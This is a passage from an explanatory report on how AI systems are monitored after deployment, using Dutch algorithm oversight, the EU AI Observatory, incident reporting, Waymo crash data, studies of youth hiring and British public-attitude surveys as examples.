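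The authority has firmer numbers on the national algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use. Ministries identified 370 algorithms while preparing for the EU's AI Act, but they and their agencies had only 199 in the register in July 2025 and 232 that November. If the two counts cover the same kinds of system, more than a third were still missing in November.

Registration is voluntary, although the government first promised in 2022 to make it compulsory. Nearly 20% of the entries that government bodies added or changed between June and December 2025 were for secure email or for removing names from documents. Only 15% concerned municipalities' core work in welfare and care, where a mistake can leave someone without income. Many municipalities had registered nothing.

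A parliamentary committee asked for a formal response to the fourth edition, and the interior ministry sent one in August 2025, six months after publication, in another *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). But the authority says the government passed up two chances in the second half of that year to make registration compulsory.

### Findings that changed supervision

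The authority has had the most influence where it could use its privacy powers. The Dutch tax office uses more than 100 algorithmic models, partly to choose which tax returns to check. The authority placed the office under closer supervision in 2024 because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) examined how the tax office justified its selection models. Staff had based many selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded their reasons. For some models, the office did not know whether a person was involved in the decision. In August, the AP asked for a plan to check the models against privacy law, including its limits on fully automated decisions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van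 discriminatie* (2025). The AP said it would monitor the repairs for several years.

In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that the tax office had failed 10 of 12 checks, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). The office still could not show that people were meaningfully involved in algorithmic decisions, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection. The inspection followed an earlier finding and a request, and it found many of the same faults.

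The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges, uses an algorithm called OxRec to help estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate announced that formulas in the tool had been swapped, so it had never predicted the risk accurately, and calculated that the risk had been misjudged in about a quarter of the recommendations (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, 2026).

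The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) gave parliament separate error rates of about 21% for general reoffending scores and 6% for violent reoffending scores. These rates fit the inspectorate's total if few people had both scores wrong. The probation service paused the tool and planned to use it again once it was repaired.

The error was in how the probation service had implemented OxRec, so a test of the original formulas would have missed it. Checking a few dozen cases by hand against the installed version could have revealed the error before anyone relied on the tool. Instead, it lasted until the inspectorate examined the system. The inspectorate had only just started supervising algorithms at the time, according to its full report, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*.

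Sometimes the data protection authority runs a test itself. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, news reports suggested that people were asking chatbots how to vote and getting biased or random answers. The authority used the statements from two established voting guides to build profiles that matched different parties, then asked four chatbots to recommend three parties for each profile. The chatbots sent most left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing ones to the PVV. They hardly ever recommended parties in the centre.

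The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots and asked the companies to improve their safeguards, but it did not order any changes. It has also checked a sample of debt collectors, some of which use AI to estimate whether debtors will pay or to search social media for information about them. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that the authority again published the risks and called for human involvement in important decisions.

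The authority should soon have stronger powers. A draft law would make it the market surveillance authority for high-risk uses of AI, according to *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal. But its total budget is due to fall to €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and to €49.4 million in 2030, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). The authority says it needs €100 million. Some privacy groups also object to its new chair, who used to defend companies such as Meta and TikTok in court, though others think that experience will be useful.

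### The EU's AI Observatory

The European Commission wants to monitor AI's effects across the EU through an AI Observatory. It promised the Observatory in its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, a plan to spread AI through at least ten sectors, including healthcare, transport, energy and farming. The Observatory is supposed to "develop key performance indicators and monitor AI developments, impact and future trends", according to the strategy, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025). The Commission planned to set it up in the second quarter of 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025).

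It is unclear whether the Observatory has started work. The closest thing to a first product came in May 2026, when the European Commission (2026) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published reports on national AI strategies and AI investment. This matches the Observatory's announced starting point. Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance* describes plans to start with public and private investment, develop indicators of AI's impact, and study how AI is changing sectors and jobs.

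Investment in AI is relatively easy to count but is a poor measure of whether AI is helping or harming anyone. Hospitals that double their spending on AI may be giving patients better care, or they may be paying for tools that their staff ignore. An indicator of impact would have to track outcomes such as missed diagnoses or waiting times, and compare hospitals that use a tool with similar ones that do not.

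The Observatory is also part of a strategy to increase AI use, so its staff may feel pressure to report success. The Dutch authority has the opposite bias, since its main job is to find breaches of people's rights. Its findings about the tax office are of little help in judging whether AI has improved tax collection.

### Incident reports and the errors nobody reports

The AI Act will give monitors another source of information. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the reports can cover discrimination as well as injuries.

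In practice this duty will begin with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Dutch authority says that incidents often stay hidden and that organisations are not preparing well enough for compulsory reporting.

A reporting deadline that starts when a fault is discovered would not have exposed the swapped formulas, because the probation service did not know about them. Even when a company knows about a problem, its warning may come late, as happened in Australia after the Medicare portal intrusion.

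People affected by an error may not notice it either. A survey for the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human involvement when an automated system makes an important decision about them (reported in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, 2026). People who don't know about this right are unlikely to complain when an organisation ignores it.

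The number of complaints can change for reasons unrelated to the number of errors. The authority received more than 13,500 privacy complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). Organisations may have broken the rules more often, or more people may have learned where to complain. Most of the complaints were about organisations that would not disclose or delete personal data, so they provide little information about AI in particular.

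The OECD runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The Dutch authority cites the monitor's finding that reports about child safety, fake media, cyberattacks and fraud make up a growing share of coverage, while the shares for self-driving vehicles and health are falling. These changes may reflect what interests journalists, so the falling share for health doesn't mean that medical AI has become safer.

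Suppose a benefits office uses AI to write letters to claimants. Before launch, testers found a wrong deadline in 0.2% of the test letters. The office sends 500,000 letters a month, so it should expect about 1,000 wrong deadlines, but it receives only 40 reports. The tool may be making far fewer mistakes than it did in the test, or it may be making them at the same rate and claimants are reporting only 4% of them.

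Staff can distinguish between these explanations by checking 5,000 randomly chosen letters against the case files. If the error rate is still 0.2%, they should find about 10 wrong deadlines. If the 40 reports cover every error, the rate is only 0.008%, and they will probably find none. A sample of 500 would be too small, because even at an error rate of 0.2%, more than a third of such samples would contain no errors.

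The sample has to be random. If staff check only letters that claimants complained about, they will miss errors that no claimant noticed. Similarly, if a model selects which tax returns inspectors examine, the inspectors will never find mistakes in the other returns. An earlier edition of the Dutch authority's report, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), has a chapter on random samples for systems that profile and select people.

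### From a test result to an indicator and back

A test result is useful after launch only if someone turns it into something a monitor can count. For the benefits letters, this could take four steps.

| Step | Example | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the known weakness | Wrong deadlines in 0.2% of letters | The tester |
| Find the affected uses | 500,000 letters a month at one benefits office | The provider and the office |
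| Choose an indicator | Wrong deadlines in 5,000 random letters each month | The office, with the monitor's advice |
| Set a level that triggers a retest | 18 or more in one month | The monitor, before launch |

The trigger has to allow for chance. With a true error rate of 0.2%, the monthly sample will average 10 errors and reach 18, causing a false alarm, only about once in 70 months. If an update doubles the error rate, the sample will reach 18 errors in about 70% of months, so the monitor will probably notice within two months. That delay may be acceptable for letters that the office can correct, but not for a tool that recommends drug doses. At two minutes a letter, the audit would take about 170 hours a month, roughly one full-time job.

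European medical-device law already contains much of this link. A manufacturer must have a plan for monitoring its device after sale, including how it will recognise a statistically significant rise in incidents, even less serious ones. It must report any such rise that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. But the manufacturer writes the plan, and a report does not automatically lead to a new test.

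For other high-risk uses, the link is mostly not yet in place. The AI Act will require providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale. Some organisations will also have to assess the risks to people's rights before they use these systems, and *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority has told them to start preparing. They will have to notify the market surveillance authority of the result, which could help it see where a weak system is in use. The Act does not specify an error rate at which anyone must retest a system.

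The AI Office already receives safety and incident reports on general-purpose models and can evaluate the models itself, but no rule sets how many incidents should trigger an evaluation. The Commission has not said whether the Office will share test results with the Observatory. Without them, the Observatory might count the hospitals that have adopted a tool without knowing the tool's main weakness.

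The Dutch chatbot test shows that monitoring can also lead to testing, as the authority tested the chatbots after news reports about them. It could do this because it had the same access to the chatbots as any member of the public. It would need cooperation or legal powers to test a bank's credit model or an employer's recruitment tool in the same way.

In Britain, the NCSC responded quickly to AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by telling organisations to reassess their defences. But neither body has announced an indicator that would show whether attacks on those organisations were increasing, or a level of attacks at which AISI should test again.

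### Counting miles as well as crashes

An incident count is much more useful when a monitor also knows how much people used the system. Transport regulators have long counted crashes per mile, and the robotaxi company Waymo can do the same because its cars record every journey. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

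A crash count alone can't show whether a self-driving fleet has become less safe, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will have about twice as many crashes even if each mile is as safe as before. For most other AI products, nobody outside the company knows how much people use them. A monitoring body that hears of 30 harmful answers from a medical chatbot can't judge whether 30 is a lot without knowing how many medical questions people asked.

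Waymo's 270 million miles can support a firm conclusion about injuries, but a much weaker one about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would average about three deaths over that distance. It would have one or none about a fifth of the time.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these events would not appear in its injury-crash rate. The company paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix,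 according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

California's decision was consistent with the crash figures because it concerned a narrower question, whether the cars could handle roadworks on a freeway. To judge that, a regulator needs to know how often the cars meet roadworks there and what they do. It also has reason to act before a crash, since a car that drives into a construction closure could kill someone the next time. A useful monitoring system would count these near misses separately and restrict only the affected use, as California did.

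### Did AI take young people's jobs?

The cause of a car crash is easier to establish than the cause of a fall in graduate hiring, because an investigator can look at what the car did. A company might hire fewer graduates because of AI, high interest rates, weak demand or earlier over-hiring. Three studies from 2026 show how much conclusions about the cause depend on what researchers measure.

| Study | What it found |
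|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations after late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

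The Stanford researchers published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* in August, and the Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* in October. Head Topics reported the Canadian results in November in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A company that normally replaces 10% of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a fifth will shrink by only 2% in the first year. Researchers could easily miss that in the total headcount, even though a graduate looking for a job would notice it immediately. The Stanford paper also rules out widespread displacement, so the disagreement is mainly about young people in certain jobs. The effects may also differ between the three countries, because their employment laws, industries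 and use of AI are different.

The Canadian result is still an important warning against attributing the whole fall in hiring to AI. If youth hiring fell by 15% in exposed jobs and by 10% in jobs where AI can do little, a researcher who looked only at the exposed jobs might blame AI for the whole 15%. The difference between the two groups is five percentage points, and even that would overstate AI's effect if rising interest rates had hurt software companies, which have many exposed jobs, more than other employers.

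Exposure is also only an estimate of what AI could do in an occupation, and an employer in an exposed industry may not use AI. Researchers could better judge whether AI affects hiring by comparing similar companies that adopted it at different times and checking whether hiring changed after each adoption. The comparison could still mislead if a company adopted AI because it already planned to cut costs.

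The AI Observatory will face these problems if it studies jobs as planned. It could publish its measure and comparison group before looking at the results, much as AISI fixes its analysis before a test. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already asks businesses whether they use AI, so the Observatory could begin by asking national statistics offices to link those answers to companies' hiring records.

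## Tracking public attitudes: the British surveys

A monitoring body has to ask people whether they noticed a harm or would accept the same risk again, because crash counts and hiring records cannot show this. The British government hoped its regular survey on data and AI would inform policy and regulation and help it check whether its measures were working, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022). For example, if benefits offices had to start explaining automated decisions, surveys before and after the change could show whether claimants felt more able to challenge one.

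Surveys can also help assess particular tools. The British charity Nesta studies the "social readiness" of AI tools for public services. As part of that work, a survey of more than 2,000 adults found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

### How the surveys find people

A unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the government's tracker survey four times between 2021 and 2024, and the research company Savanta carried out the latest wave. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) explains that Savanta drew the main sample from an online panel, using quotas for characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Savanta also telephoned 200 people who were uncomfortable with tasks such as online banking, and reported their answers separately.

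The other main survey is the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which covered more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The second wave, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), used a panel whose members had been picked at random and invited to join. Of the 5,650 members asked to take part, 62% did, a high rate that leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel. The institutes included extra people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the results to match the population.

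In July 2026 DSIT (2026) published a much larger survey, which covers science and digital skills as well as AI. DSIT wrote to randomly chosen addresses, and a quarter of the households replied.

| | Government tracker | Ada Lovelace and Turing survey | DSIT Public Engagement Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest fieldwork | July–August 2024 | October–November 2024 | November 2025–March 2026 |
| Respondents | 4,947 online and 200 by phone | 3,513 | 30,698 |
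| Recruitment | Online panel with quotas | Randomly recruited panel | Random addresses |
| People who use the internet little | Separate phone sample | 222 phone interviews in the main sample | Paper questionnaire |
| Earlier waves | Three | One | None |

Recruitment matters because people who join online survey panels may be keener on technology than other people. In the tracker, 60% of respondents had used an AI chatbot in the previous three months. More than a year later, the DSIT survey of random addresses found that 56% used AI that writes or speaks like a person. The questions were not identical, but chatbot use is unlikely to have fallen, so the online panel probably overstated it.

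### Who runs the tracker now

The government broke up DSIT in July 2026, moving AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service to the culture department (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The announcement does not mention the tracker or the unit that ran it. The Cabinet Office would be the tracker's natural owner, but this is unconfirmed.

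The tracker was meant to be annual, but no fifth wave appears to have been published. If the government has dropped it, the series stops just before the period in which AI changed most. The DSIT survey cannot replace the tracker because it asks different questions and has no earlier wave to compare with.

### What people think of particular uses

The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey asked about eight uses of AI separately, because people who welcome one may reject another. These are the results for six of them:

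| Use | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robots that help with care | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Deciding who can get welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

Cancer detection was also popular, with 86% calling it beneficial, although 64% feared that doctors would rely on it too much. Many people saw both benefits and risks in the same technology. At least 30% must have thought police facial recognition both beneficial and worrying, since the percentages for each view add up to 130%.

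Concern about police facial recognition was 57% among Black respondents and 52% among Asian respondents, compared with a national average of 39%. Only 198 Black people took part, so their figure has a margin of error of at least seven points, but the gap from the average is too large to be due to chance.

Between the two waves, concern rose for all six uses covered in both, while most views of the benefits barely changed. The share of people worried about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59%. The addition of Northern Ireland to the second wave could not have caused this 15-point rise, because it has only 3% of the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute still advises caution in comparing the waves, because the samples differed in make-up and the surveys did not follow the same people over time.

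In the tracker's 2024 survey, 52% of respondents expected AI to have a good effect on healthcare and 49% on crime prevention, while 40% expected it to harm job opportunities for themselves and their families. Monthly use of chatbots for personal purposes rose from 34% to 40% in a year.

People with little digital experience, whom the tracker surveyed by phone, were more pessimistic. Of this group, 51% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 29% of the online sample. DSIT gives a base of only 77 people for the phone figure, so it could be out by 11 percentage points either way, but even 40% would be higher than the online figure.

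### How big a change has to be

If 4,000 people answer a question in each wave and about half say yes, the standard-error formula used earlier for AISI's test scores gives each result a margin of about 1.5 points either way. The difference between two waves includes the error of both, so its margin is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points. A rise from 50% to 53% would therefore be statistically significant, but a rise to 51% would not. Detecting a one-point rise would require about 19,000 people in each wave.

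The share of the tracker's respondents expecting AI to have a good effect on healthcare fell from 57% in 2022 to 51% in 2023, which is a real change by this standard. The rise to 52% in 2024 could easily be due to chance.

These margins are the best case. Weighting usually makes results less precise, and if it increased the variance by half, the 2.2-point margin would become 2.7 points. The formula also assumes a random sample, so it doesn't account for bias in an online panel. A survey with 100 questions will produce about five "significant" changes even if nobody's views have changed, so a single surprising result is best checked against the next wave.

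A real change in attitudes may also have little to do with AI. Trust in the government to act in people's interests rose from 31% to 38% between the tracker's last two waves, but the 2024 interviews began days after a general election brought in a new government.

### How wording and definitions change the answer

In 2023, 14% of people in the tracker expected AI to be good for society, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. In 2024 the figure was 43%. Most of the increase probably comes from a change in how DSIT grouped the answers.

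| Score from 0 to 10 | Label in 2023 | Label in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Negative | Negative |
| 4 | Neutral | Negative |
| 5 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 6–7 | Neutral | Positive |
| 8–10 | Positive | Positive |

Someone who answered 6 both times would have been counted as neutral the first time and positive the second. DSIT disclosed the new grouping in a footnote, but a reader who saw only the two headlines would badly misread the trend. The newer DSIT survey uses a scale from 1 to 10, which has no middle number, so its results fit neither grouping.

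Small differences in how a survey question is framed can also matter. In the DSIT survey, 10% of people who used generative AI, or about 6% of all adults, had sought help with emotional or relationship issues in the past three months. AISI's figure for emotional support is much higher, at 33%, but it also includes social interaction and covers a whole year. A regulator deciding whether to test chatbots for emotional harm would need to know which behaviour each figure covers.

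Many respondents are also judging something they have only just learned about. Since 59% were worried about AI in welfare decisions and only 18% had heard of it, at least 41% of the public were worried about a use that was new to them. Their answers are genuine reactions to a short description, not evidence of how the systems treat claimants, and a different description might have produced different answers.

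### What people say and what they do

People often use AI tools they say they distrust. In the DSIT survey, 74% thought AI might give inaccurate information, yet 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* also reports that half the country uses AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

People can use AI and still be sincerely worried about it. Someone may ask a chatbot for a recipe but refuse to let it write a job application. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 67% had used or would consider using chatbots to search for answers, but only 53% for job applications. Others use AI because their employer expects it. Use of a benefits system is even weaker evidence of trust in it, because a claimant who needs the money cannot go elsewhere.

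Respondents to the tracker also chose between pairs of hypothetical arrangements for sharing personal data. The organisations involved accounted for more than 70% of the choice and the safeguards for 15%. If people judge AI the same way, who runs a test may reassure them more than how thorough it is, and their confidence would then be a poor guide to safety.

### Support for testing and for a regulator

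Support for public control of AI is strong, but its size depends on the question.

- In the DSIT survey, 59% strongly agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, and another 21% tended to agree.
- In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%.
- Later polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*.
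- A King's College London survey found that two-thirds wanted AI companies closely regulated even if this slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

The King's College figure is the most useful of these for the argument over a British regulator, because the question included a drawback. People readily agree that something should be safer when nobody mentions what they might lose. None of these questions covered whether people would still want a regulator if British customers got new models later or not at all, which is the drawback ministers warn about.

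The evidence on testing before release is less direct. More than 75% of people in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey thought it "very important" that the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, have a range of safety powers. This implies support for outside checks, but the combined figure doesn't show how many people want every frontier model tested independently, or want a regulator to be able to stop a launch. In a future wave, researchers could ask about each of these separately, with and without mentioning a delay to release.

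Opinion can also change quickly with the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in concern in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI. A government that measured support only in such a week might overestimate how long that support would last.

### What a regulator can do with the results

Public attitudes are not evidence of safety. Two-thirds of people thought facial recognition would be more accurate than police officers at identifying wanted criminals and missing people, but only a test can show whether it is. The public can also miss a serious fault. A survey of Dutch offenders, for example, would not have revealed that the formulas in the probation service's risk tool had been swapped.

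Surveys can help testers decide what to look for. For welfare decisions, 60% of respondents feared that AI would not take account of individual differences. A tester could include claimants with irregular earnings or shared custody of a child, instead of relying on typical cases. Black and Asian people were more concerned about facial recognition, which is a good reason to report false matches separately for each ethnic group, even if the overall error rate is low.

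Surveys can also show which risks people are prepared to accept. Only 8% of respondents thought accuracy mattered more than being able to explain an AI system's decision, so a test that measured accuracy alone would leave out something most people care about. But a regulator should not set a pass mark by majority opinion, because most people might accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority.

There is no clear example so far of a regulator changing its tests because of these surveys. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023), the government said the tracker's findings would continue to underpin its approach to AI, but it did not link them to any particular test. Regulators are still collecting this kind of evidence. Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, commissioned a poll on how people use AI and what they think of it, published on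 4 December 2026 as Savanta's *AI Polling* (2026).
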